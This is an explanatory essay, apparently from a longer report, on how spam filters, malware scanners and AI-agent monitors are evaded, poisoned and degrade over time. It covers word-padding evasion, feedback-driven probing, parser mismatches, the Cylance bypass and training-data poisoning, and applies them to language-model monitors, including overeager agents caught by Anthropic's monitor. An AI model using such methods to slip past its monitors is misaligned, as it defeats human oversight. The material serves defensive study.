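Adding twenty words raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 20% to 100%. The adjusted filter lowered it to 19% and blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

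The recovery depends on strong assumptions. The simulated spammer knows every number in the original filter but doesn't know that anyone has adjusted it. The adjusted filter is given how much effort each disguise takes and assumes the spammer will always use the easiest one that works. Taken literally, its rule lets through undisguised spam that would have been easy to disguise, because the simulated spammer would always have disguised it. A spammer who sent such messages undisguised could therefore do better against this filter than one who disguised them. The same rule also helps explain why the filter blocked fewer legitimate messages.

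When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other in the added-words version of the game, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that the spammer used in one round looked suspicious to the filter in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again. The adjusted filter still did better than an ordinary one in every round.

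### Random words and chosen words

Real spammers didn't know the filter's numbers, and people disagreed about whether they could manage without them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions matched commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said that extra words fooled Bayesian ones, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said they had little effect. (Much of what he calls "poisoning" is evasion in the sense used here.)

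He had tested the idea in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the sender a way to learn which messages had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian system on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

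Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to learn how to reach one person. The words they found might not work on anyone else, if each person's filter learns from their own mail. Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are ones such as friends' names and terms from the recipient's work, which strangers can't know.

Large email services, however, can use one filter for everybody. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two shared filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both methods add up a number for each word, but maximum entropy chooses the numbers to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

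Random dictionary words backfired. So many spammers were already using them that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words helped, but usually only if the spammer added about a thousand or more. Words that were common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without any contact with the filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed fewer still:

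| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses from public text | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Best words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate. But it was easier to fool because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding the word it weighted most heavily toward legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to which filter would better resist a spammer who could run tests. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, which forced the spammer to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to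 fool than naive Bayes.

Sending test messages is more worthwhile for an attacker when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. Popular agent monitors are more like Hotmail's filter than POPFile, because the same weaknesses affect all their users.

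Spammers can also evade a filter without reconstructing it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption by Dalvi and colleagues that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one that passes, and learns only whether the filter blocks each test message. They studied filters that, like naive Bayes, add up a weight for each word. If all changes count equally, the attacker can always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one that works, and the number of tests required grows manageably with the size of the vocabulary. Yet for the same filters, working out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The proof doesn't extend to language models, whose verdicts aren't simple sums, but it shows that a detector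 can be easy to evade even when it is hard to analyze.

Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. When words found by testing were added to spam, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less of it, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 more messages, in which the spam was disguised in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. Afterward, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more.

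The spammer in this test didn't look for new words after the retraining, so the result shows only that retraining repairs a known weakness. Whether it prevents the next one wasn't tested. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for hardening agents and monitors depend on much the same assumption.

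### Feedback and repeated tries

Willison's patient attacker can succeed without learning from failed attempts. If a detector misses a share *m* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 5%, 20 tries give a 64% chance. With Graham-Cumming's 0.04%, an attacker needs about 1,700 tries for a 50% chance. Someone who wants a single large fraudulent payment may accept those odds.

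One delivered message is worth almost nothing to a spammer. If 0.04% of messages padded with random words get past the filter, a million of them yield about 400 deliveries, and another million yield about the same. But if the spammer finds out which messages arrived, the next million can all use words that worked. With a word list as good as those Lowd and Meek found, about 500,000 of them would get through, until somebody retrained the filter.

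The formula can also overestimate or underestimate how quickly an attacker will succeed, because it treats each try as an independent guess. An attacker with feedback can improve on the last attempt, and so may succeed sooner than predicted. Without feedback, tries may be less useful than independent guesses. For example, a naive Bayes filter always gives the same message the same verdict, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing.

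Graham-Cumming concluded that cutting off feedback defeats attacks that depend on it. For email, this means not loading remote images and not returning delivery errors, since either can show a spammer what happened to a message. Lowd and Meek considered a filter that sometimes gives the wrong answer on purpose. They doubted that it would help much, because a spammer can average out random errors by sending more tests, and each wrong answer also misclassifies somebody's mail.

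Google's experience suggests that limits on testing raise the attacker's costs but don't stop the attacks. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) advises developers to reveal as little as possible about each verdict, delay what they do reveal, and limit how often any account or internet address can test the system. He says these limits, now common across the industry, have helped create a very active black market in accounts and addresses.

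Malware authors can get feedback more easily, because they can run commercial virus scanners or pay someone else to do it. In May 2025 the Netherlands Police, working with American and Finnish authorities, shut down AVCheck, one of the largest services that let criminals test malware against many scanners before using it. The police called a good service of this kind essential for malware attacks. Criminals pay for these tests, which is good evidence that the feedback is useful to them, but it doesn't show how much the feedback raises their success rate.

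How much feedback an attacker gets from an agent monitor depends on where the attacker is. Someone who plants text on a web page learns little from failure. If no payment arrives, the monitor may have blocked it, the agent may have ignored the text, or no agent may have read the page. A hijacked agent in Claude Code gets much more feedback, because Claude Code returns the monitor's reason for each block, contrary to Bursztein's advice.

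Claude Code's limit on repeated blocks hinders such testing within a session, but an attacker can still practice on their own copy of the agent. Even then, the monitoring model normally runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, so the company running it could look for accounts that submit many variations of the same attack. The seller of a virus scanner that runs entirely on the customer's computer cannot do this.

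### When the detector and the recipient read different things

Attackers can also avoid having to search for innocent words by giving the detector something different from what the recipient sees. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only one of several parts of an email. The spammer filled a hidden part with the names of reputable websites, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favour. Bursztein gives no success rate for the trick. The researchers who hid requests for favourable reviews in white type also relied on software reading text that people would not see.

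Network security had faced a version of this problem twenty years earlier. An intrusion detection sensor copies the traffic on a network and searches it for signs of known attacks. The traffic travels in small packets, and the sensor has to predict how the receiving machine will handle each one. But operating systems differ in which faulty packets they accept, and a machine short of memory may discard a packet the sensor has already read. An attacker can send packets that only the sensor or only the machine will accept, so that the sensor reconstructs a harmless message while the machine receives an attack.

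Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four of the most popular commercial network intrusion detection sensors, and all four were vulnerable. The traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to show how the receiving machine will interpret it, so better rules for recognising attacks wouldn't have helped. The sensors also only watched the traffic, so it kept flowing if an attacker crashed one. A monitor that must approve each of an AI agent's actions avoids this second problem, as long as the software treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

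Virus scanners must interpret files much as these sensors interpret traffic. Before looking for a virus, a scanner must decide what type of file it has and find the parts that might contain harmful code. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) reported 45 ways to make scanners get this wrong while at least one ordinary application still opened the file normally. The attacks changed only the information that describes a file's structure and left the virus unchanged.

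The researchers tested 36 virus scanners with five simple viruses, using the scanners as a mail server or network gateway would. They counted a success only when a scanner that had recognised the original file failed to recognise the altered one. All 36 scanners could be evaded by disguising a file's type, and all 36 by disguising its structure. One of the 45 methods worked on 35 of the scanners. Software on the recipient's computer can sometimes catch a virus later, for example when the user opens a file extracted from an archive.

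Jana and Shmatikov doubt that anyone can build a scanner that reads files correctly, which would be the obvious remedy. Different applications read the same file in different ways, and the scanner would have to imitate all of them, including their bugs, and keep up with every new version. The scanner also can't reject all files that break the rules of their format. By one estimate they cite, up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation break those rules, and blocking all of those programs would make the scanner useless.

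They suggest having the application interpret the file first, in a process with so few privileges that a malicious file can do little harm, and then pass the result to the scanner. The scanner would no longer have to predict how the application will read the file. They didn't build or test such a system, and it would need cooperation between antivirus companies and other software makers.

An agent monitor has the same difficulty whenever it judges text that another program will interpret, such as the command in Rehberger's attack on Claude Code. Applied here, Jana and Shmatikov's suggestion would mean giving the monitor the output of ordinary software, such as a list of the files that a command would change.

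If the monitor judges a web page, developers can give it exactly the text that the agent received. The monitor and the agent may still interpret that text differently if they are different models. Using the same model for both would make this less likely, but the monitor would then share the agent's weaknesses.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

By the late 2010s some companies were selling virus scanners that relied mainly on machine learning. One was Cylance PROTECT, then owned by BlackBerry, which used a neural network to classify programs as harmful or harmless. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that they had found a way to get most known malware past it.

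They had found that the model relied heavily on the text inside a program, and that it treated text from a certain video game as a strong sign that the program was safe. Adding some of that text to a malicious program was often enough to get it classified as harmless. The harmful code stayed the same, just as the advertisement did in a spam message padded with innocent words. Although a neural network doesn't simply add up a number for each word, harmless material could still outweigh harmful material in this one.

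Ashkenazy said it took about a week to do the analysis, develop the bypass and write the announcement, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put the rate for the larger sample at over 83%.

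Cylance reported a 50% success rate in its own tests. Even that is high, since an attacker with several malicious programs would need only a few tries. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publicises software vulnerabilities, describes the attacker's effort as low at either rate. Even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because they didn't have to rewrite the malware.

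A detector can be designed so that harmless material never lowers the score. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a classifier that nobody can evade by adding features to a file, and Microsoft reported in July 2019 that it was using such models in its antivirus product. A spam filter built this way would leave the example message at +3 whatever innocent words the spammer added. But innocent words couldn't lower the score of an honest message containing a few suspicious words either, so the design can increase false alarms.

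Skylight hadn't warned Cylance before publishing. Cylance replied that the technique was "not a universal bypass" but a way past one of the product's components in certain circumstances. Another component might still stop a program that the neural network had passed, but the published success rates don't measure how often this would have happened.

Within three days, Cylance released a fix that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company said this fully solved the problem. It also defended machine learning as the most effective tool against malware and said such models are "designed to evolve".

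The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised customers to keep other protections in place. It based that judgment on how easily researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, rather than on a test of the repaired product.

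## How long a learned detector lasts

Cylance said its models were "designed to evolve". Any learned detector has to be, because its inputs keep changing. Researchers call this change drift or concept drift. Some drift has nothing to do with attackers. For example, when Android gains new functions, legitimate apps start using them and no longer resemble the apps in a detector's training data. According to *FARM* (2026), which studies Windows malware, malware drifts both when new families of related programs appear and when known families change.

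Methods for coping with drift usually treat the change as independent of the detector. Dalvi and colleagues objected that these methods don't allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Spammers, for example, started breaking up suspicious words with punctuation because filters were looking for those words. A developer who measures how quickly a detector declines can retrain it in time, but if attackers are responding to the detector, the rate measured for one version may not hold for the next.

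Most studies of how detectors age test a detector on old malware whose writers had never tried to evade it. They probably underestimate how fast a popular detector declines once attackers start targeting it.

### Three rules for testing on later malware

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested how well published detectors of Android malware would do on apps newer than their training data. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next two years, following three rules:

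1. Every training app must be older than every test app. Researchers often shuffle all their apps and hold some back for testing, which lets a detector train on close relatives of the malware in the test.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling new apps from old ones.
3. The share of malware in the test must be realistic, which for Android means roughly 10%.

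The third rule matters because researchers score detectors by F1, which depends on the share of test apps that are malicious. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 test apps are malicious, it raises 80 real alarms and 45 false ones, and its F1 is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 real alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 is 0.89.

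Two well-known detectors did much worse under these rules. Drebin gives each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, a weight and adds the weights up. MaMaDroid looks at which functions in the app call which others. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested on later apps instead of shuffling them, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. MaMaDroid had reported up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues say the problem is widespread and affected their own earlier work too.

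### Area under time

A single score for two years hides when a detector declined, while 24 monthly scores are awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a summary called area under time (AUT):

AUT(*f*, *N*) = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*k*) is the detector's score in month *k*, often F1, and *N* is the number of months. Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and their sum, 2.10, divided by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT. A developer who retrains every two months should prefer the first detector, and one who can't retrain may prefer the second.

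In the Android test, a neural network that used the same features as Drebin had the best AUT over two years, 0.64 compared with Drebin's 0.58, but Drebin did better for the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that methods like Drebin's rely too heavily on a few features, which go out of date. Heavy reliance on a few words also made Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter easy to fool.

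How fast a detector declines depends on the kind of malware. In an extended version of *TESSERACT* that covers 259,230 Android apps over five years, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

### Choosing what experts label

A developer can retrain a detector on newer apps, but first somebody has to determine which of them are malicious. In active learning, experts label only the apps about which the detector is least certain. Pendlebury and colleagues compared several ways of using experts over the 24 months. The last two columns show AUT for F1:

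| Remedy | Apps labelled | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Monthly retraining, least certain 1% labelled | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Monthly retraining, least certain 5% labelled | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Monthly retraining, least certain 25% labelled | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Monthly retraining, everything labelled | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, labelling about one app a day brought more than half the benefit of labelling them all. Labelling every app would have taken about 99 labels a day, and an average company can manage 80, according to one cited estimate. Even with every app labelled, Drebin scored below the 0.91 it reached in the shuffled test, presumably because each month's new malware arrived before the detector had learned from it.

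Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, looked for a better way to choose which apps experts should label. Their network learns to place members of the same malware family very close together, all malware fairly close together, and harmless apps far from the malware. Experts then label the apps that fit this arrangement worst, such as an app that lies between the harmless apps and the malware.

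The F1 score of a detector that Chen and colleagues trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a detector without updates missed 38% of malware on average. When experts labelled 200 apps a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and their new method missed 9%. On a second collection, with test apps from 2020 and 2021, the new method missed about 28% whether experts labelled 50, 100 or 200 apps a month. The number of monthly labels that works for one collection of apps may therefore be too small for another.

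### Refusing to rule on unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also withhold its verdict on an unfamiliar app and leave the decision to a person. Jordaney and colleagues proposed a system for this, Transcend, in 2017. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed it into Transcendent, which works as follows:

1. The detector gives a new app a provisional label, such as "harmless".
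2. Transcendent scores how unusual the app is compared with earlier apps that have that label. With Drebin, an app is more unusual the closer it lies to the boundary between harmless and malicious.
3. It calculates *p*, the share of those earlier apps that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If *p* is below a threshold, it withholds the verdict and quarantines the app.

If 20 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps are at least as unusual as the new one, *p* is 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 would quarantine the new app.

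Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without quarantine, its performance fell below random guessing in under a year. Two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, which Barbero and colleagues describe as doubling the detector's lifespan. Over all four years, quarantine raised AUT from 0.44–0.48 to 0.76–0.95.

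These higher scores cover only the apps that were not quarantined. Experts still had to examine the quarantined apps, about 26 a day on average, and the share of apps quarantined grew each year. Quarantine therefore prevents many of the detector's errors by having experts examine those apps instead.

The detector's output probabilities were a poor substitute for *p*. When Barbero and colleagues used them to decide what to quarantine, AUT was only 0.39 to 0.53. In the earlier comparison by Pendlebury and colleagues, a similar rule helped Drebin but lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. A detector can assign a high probability to the wrong answer on a new kind of input, so a monitor's reported confidence may not reveal which cases are unfamiliar.

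The original tests of Transcend made drift look easier to spot than it is, because its developers had combined two separate collections of apps and the newer malware differed unusually sharply from the old. Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on apps that had changed naturally, but nobody had designed those apps to look familiar to it. An attacker who knew about the quarantine would have a reason to design apps that do.

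### The wait for reliable labels

All these remedies need correct labels, and the experiments supplied them unrealistically fast. Chen and colleagues used the verdicts that antivirus products eventually reached, rather than having an expert label the apps each month. Their detector therefore received within a month labels that the antivirus industry may have taken much longer to establish. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps from after 2016, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

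Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a waiting period into *EMBER2024*, their dataset of 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. They collected antivirus verdicts when each file appeared and again at least 90 days later. A file counted as harmless only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance. The later scans revealed 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. A detector trained on the first verdicts would have learned to treat these files as harmless.

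Suppose a developer retrains a detector every month but waits 90 days for labels. The newest labeled examples are three months old when training starts and four months old by the next round. Chen and colleagues' detector lost almost a quarter of its F1 score in six months, so this delay could cancel much of the benefit of frequent retraining. Experts can label examples sooner, but they probably make more mistakes on new malware, where the detector most needs correct labels.

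Slow labels also make it hard to notice that a detector is declining, because nobody can calculate its current miss rate until the labels arrive. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the incoming files instead. Sudden changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual ones need more sophisticated methods. Detecting a change in the files does not show that the detector is making more mistakes.

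### Detectors that age slowly

Some detectors work well for weeks without retraining. Joyce and colleagues trained a malware detector on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files, and they concluded that it could withstand several weeks of drift.

The detector did much worse on malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. In the ordinary test, it rated a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.3% of the time. When the malicious file came from the missed group, that rose to 4.6%, so a detector with a good average score can still do poorly on the malware that is hardest to catch. Many of the missed files were no newer than the training data, so age can't explain the whole difference.

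The evidence about spam is weaker. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained filters on spam from individual years and tested them on spam from 2000 to 2016. The filter from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001, while those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period. But there was little spam from 2000 to train on, and the legitimate mail in every test came from one company, Enron, around 2000 and 2001. The later filters may have learned to recognise old business mail, which is the error that Pendlebury and colleagues' second rule is meant to prevent. Spam did change, however. Words such as "Viagra" and "free" were strong signs of it in 2000, but by 2015 foreign character encodings and Russian web addresses mattered more.

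A detector may last longer if it looks at what a program does instead of how its file is built. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) ran Windows programs in a sandbox and gave reports of their behaviour to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model wrote 13,998 detection rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers kept 8,648, discarding any that flagged even one of 7,006 harmless programs. If a program matched only a few groups of similar rules, the model decided whether it was malicious.

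They compared this system with a conventional detector that examines files without running them. Both learned from malware that had appeared by September 2019. A year later, the conventional detector was missing 15% of new malware from families it had trained on. The rules and the language model together missed between 3% and 7% each month.

Saul and colleagues suggest that attackers can easily change a file's structure but find it harder to invent new ways of doing harm. They also credit the language model's general knowledge. In another malware dataset, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malicious samples. A conventional detector might therefore treat it as a warning sign, whereas a language model would recognise it as the name of a music service.

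The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote of the conventional detector, the rules and the language model. Without new labels, it missed 3.6% of malware and flagged 0.03% of harmless programs. The conventional detector missed 4.2% and flagged 0.08%, even when retrained monthly on new expert labels. The language model alone flagged 8.8% of harmless programs, so its knowledge was useful mainly when combined with rules that ordinary software could check.

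Gemini 3 Pro was released years after this malware appeared, so its training data might have included information about it. When Saul and colleagues repeated the experiment with malware from 2026, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the earlier result. But the 2026 test didn't track the rules' performance over a year, so it can't confirm that they lose accuracy slowly.

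### What carries over to a language-model monitor

The closest evidence about a language model used as a detector concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own safety rules. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to detect jailbreaks, using one month of labelled prompts from 2023. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Evidently, a language model trained for a narrow task like this can still miss more attacks over time, despite its broad knowledge.

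Piet and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, which cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels did no better. The method works only if the initial detector is good and attacks change slowly enough for it to label most new ones correctly. When the detector began with one week of labelled prompts and was retrained monthly, it missed 4.4% of attacks, even at a looser false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

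None of these studies followed an agent monitor over time, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. A monitor that checks whether the user requested a payment should lose accuracy slowly, because the check stays the same when attackers change their wording. That advantage may disappear against an attacker who practises, as most of Claude Opus 5's resistance did when Gray Swan strengthened its automated attacker. A monitor could remain reliable on ordinary cases for a year and then fail within days of an attacker finding a weakness.

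Language models also rarely stay in service for very long. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during Saul and colleagues' 2026 test, so they had to continue with its successor. A newer monitor has more recent knowledge and has often been trained against more recent attacks. But the developer has to set the blocking threshold again, and earlier measurements of the old monitor's miss rate no longer apply. The agent changes too, and a new agent with new tools will do harmless things that the monitor has never encountered, so false alarms can rise even if attackers do nothing new.

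The counterpart to quarantine is asking the user. Barbero and colleagues set an upper limit of 15% on withheld verdicts when choosing their thresholds. If OpenAI's automated reviewer had withheld its verdict on 15% of the 720 actions it examined in the company's example, the user would have faced 108 questions instead of 3. That is far fewer than 720, but it may be enough to bring back the habit of approving without reading.

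The biggest difference from malware is probably that confirmed cases are scarce. Pendlebury and colleagues had 12,735 malicious apps, while Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overeager agents to test its monitor on. The monitor missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A monitor could therefore get considerably worse between two such tests without anyone being able to tell.

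Labels for an agent's actions are also harder to obtain. No group of 70 independent products checks whether an agent should have deleted a file, and the answer may depend on what the user meant. Users will notice some harms, such as a missing folder, within minutes, but they may not learn about a stolen password for months.

Developers partly avoid these problems by generating attacks themselves. They can produce any number of labelled attacks without delay, but these synthetic attacks go out of date unless somebody keeps adding the methods real attackers use. To learn those methods, a developer has to look at the monitor's traffic, some of which attackers have written.

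## Whether a detector can safely learn from what attackers send

Spammers write much of the mail that a spam filter learns from. Even if every label is correct, the filter can get worse, because spammers choose what their messages contain. A developer who retrains an agent monitor on attacks found in its traffic takes the same risk.

### Poisoning and probing

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) classifies attacks on learned detectors in three ways. The first is whether the attacker poisons the training data (a "causative" attack) or only probes a finished detector (an "exploratory" one). The second is whether the attacker wants misses or false alarms. The third is whether the attack targets particular inputs or aims to make the detector unreliable in general.

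For a monitor that checks payments, the first two distinctions give four cases:

| | Attacker wants misses | Attacker wants false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Influences training | The monitor learns to treat a kind of fraud as normal | The monitor learns to block honest payments |
| Only probes | The attacker finds a fraudulent payment that the monitor approves | The attacker finds text that makes the monitor block an honest payment |

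A targeted attacker might want the monitor to block payments to one competitor, while an indiscriminate attacker might want to cause so many false alarms that users switch the monitor off, letting any fraud through.

### How 101 messages spoiled a filter

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Like naive Bayes, it scores each word separately:

score = (*H* × *s*) / (*H* × *s* + *S* × *h*)

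Here *H* and *S* are the numbers of honest and spam messages in the training data, and *h* and *s* are how many of each contain the word. A score near 0 suggests honest mail and a score near 1 suggests spam. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a single score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message spam above 0.9, honest up to 0.15 and "unsure" in between.

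If a filter is trained on 5,000 honest and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 20 of the honest ones and 2 of the spam has a score of (5,000 × 2) / (5,000 × 2 + 5,000 × 20), or about 0.09. Suppose an attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and somebody correctly labels them as spam. *S* rises to 5,101 and *s* to 103. The score becomes (5,000 × 103) / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20), or about 0.83, so the word now counts heavily against a message instead of in its favour.

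The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on email from Enron with spam added. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and every attack message was labelled as spam in the training data.

An attacker who knew only the victims' language could send messages containing tens of thousands of common words. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues considered it unusable. At 2% of the training data, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined, so a check on length could have caught this version of the attack.

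The targeted attack was less conspicuous. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. In a test with 20 target messages, 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages, guessing 30% of each target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

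### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Train a small filter on 20 randomly chosen messages and test it on 50 others.
2. Add the suspect message to the 20, train again and repeat the test.
3. Do this with five different random samples and average the change in errors.
4. Discard the suspect message if it makes the filter significantly worse.

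This method caught every message from the indiscriminate attack and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more honest test messages on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message caused 4.4 more such errors, so a threshold between those numbers separated the two groups.

The test failed against the targeted attack because it used old mail, and the attack affected a message that hadn't arrived yet. A developer who retrains a monitor has the same problem. The developer can use known cases to check whether a new training example makes the monitor worse in general, but doesn't know which future payment the attacker is targeting. The test also requires ten rounds of training for each suspect example, which is trivial for a program that counts words but takes a lot of computation for a language model.

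Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages.

### One-word spam

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had found poisoning much less effective. He tested whether an attacker could get spam delivered by filling a filter's memory with junk. His filter estimated how common each suspicious word was in spam, so a flood of spam without those words would make them all look rarer.

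He ran 6,658 legitimate messages and 3,417 spam messages from his own mail through a naive Bayes filter that learned from its own classifications. He mixed in extra spam messages whose body was a single made-up word. With 100 of these for every real spam message, the filter's catch rate for real spam fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. Getting 101 spam messages delivered had taken 341,700 extra messages, and the filter had become slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

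Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". A filter's owner could defeat this version of the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's stored data, or by not training it automatically on its own classifications.

The two experiments are compatible because the attackers had different goals. In both, the attacker's messages entered the training data labelled as spam. Such messages can easily make innocent words look suspicious, and Nelson's attacker had to supply only 1% of the messages to do it. Making suspicious words look innocent this way is much harder, and Graham-Cumming's attacker supplied about 97% of all the messages for a small gain. A spammer who wants the filter to miss spam would do better to get spam into the training data labelled as honest mail.

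### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Gmail lets users report that a message in the spam folder isn't spam, and spammers have tried to use these reports to poison its filter. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attempts are good evidence that spammers thought poisoning worthwhile, but Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result.

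Bursztein recommends that developers limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses. Before releasing a new detector, they should compare it with the old one on the same traffic and require it to give the right verdicts on a fixed collection of attacks and normal content. He warns that people will also abuse any feedback mechanism to harm legitimate users, so a complaint should never lead directly to a penalty.

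Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky poisoned one of their own spam models and then tried similar checks. The model quarantines suspicious email and learns automatically from the verdicts of the company's main filter. The researchers wanted it to quarantine all mail from one chosen business, and they succeeded when poisoned messages made up about 5% of the training data, or some 5 million messages if the model trained on 100 million. An attack that affected only mail sent on a particular date needed 0.1%, or about 100,000 messages.

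Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or recall, since one company's mail is a tiny part of the total. The researchers detected most of the attacks by comparing how the old and new models scored legitimate mail. But this failed when they set the date a year ahead, because the poisoned model behaved normally until then. Releasing the model to a few customers first would not have revealed the problem, for the same reason.

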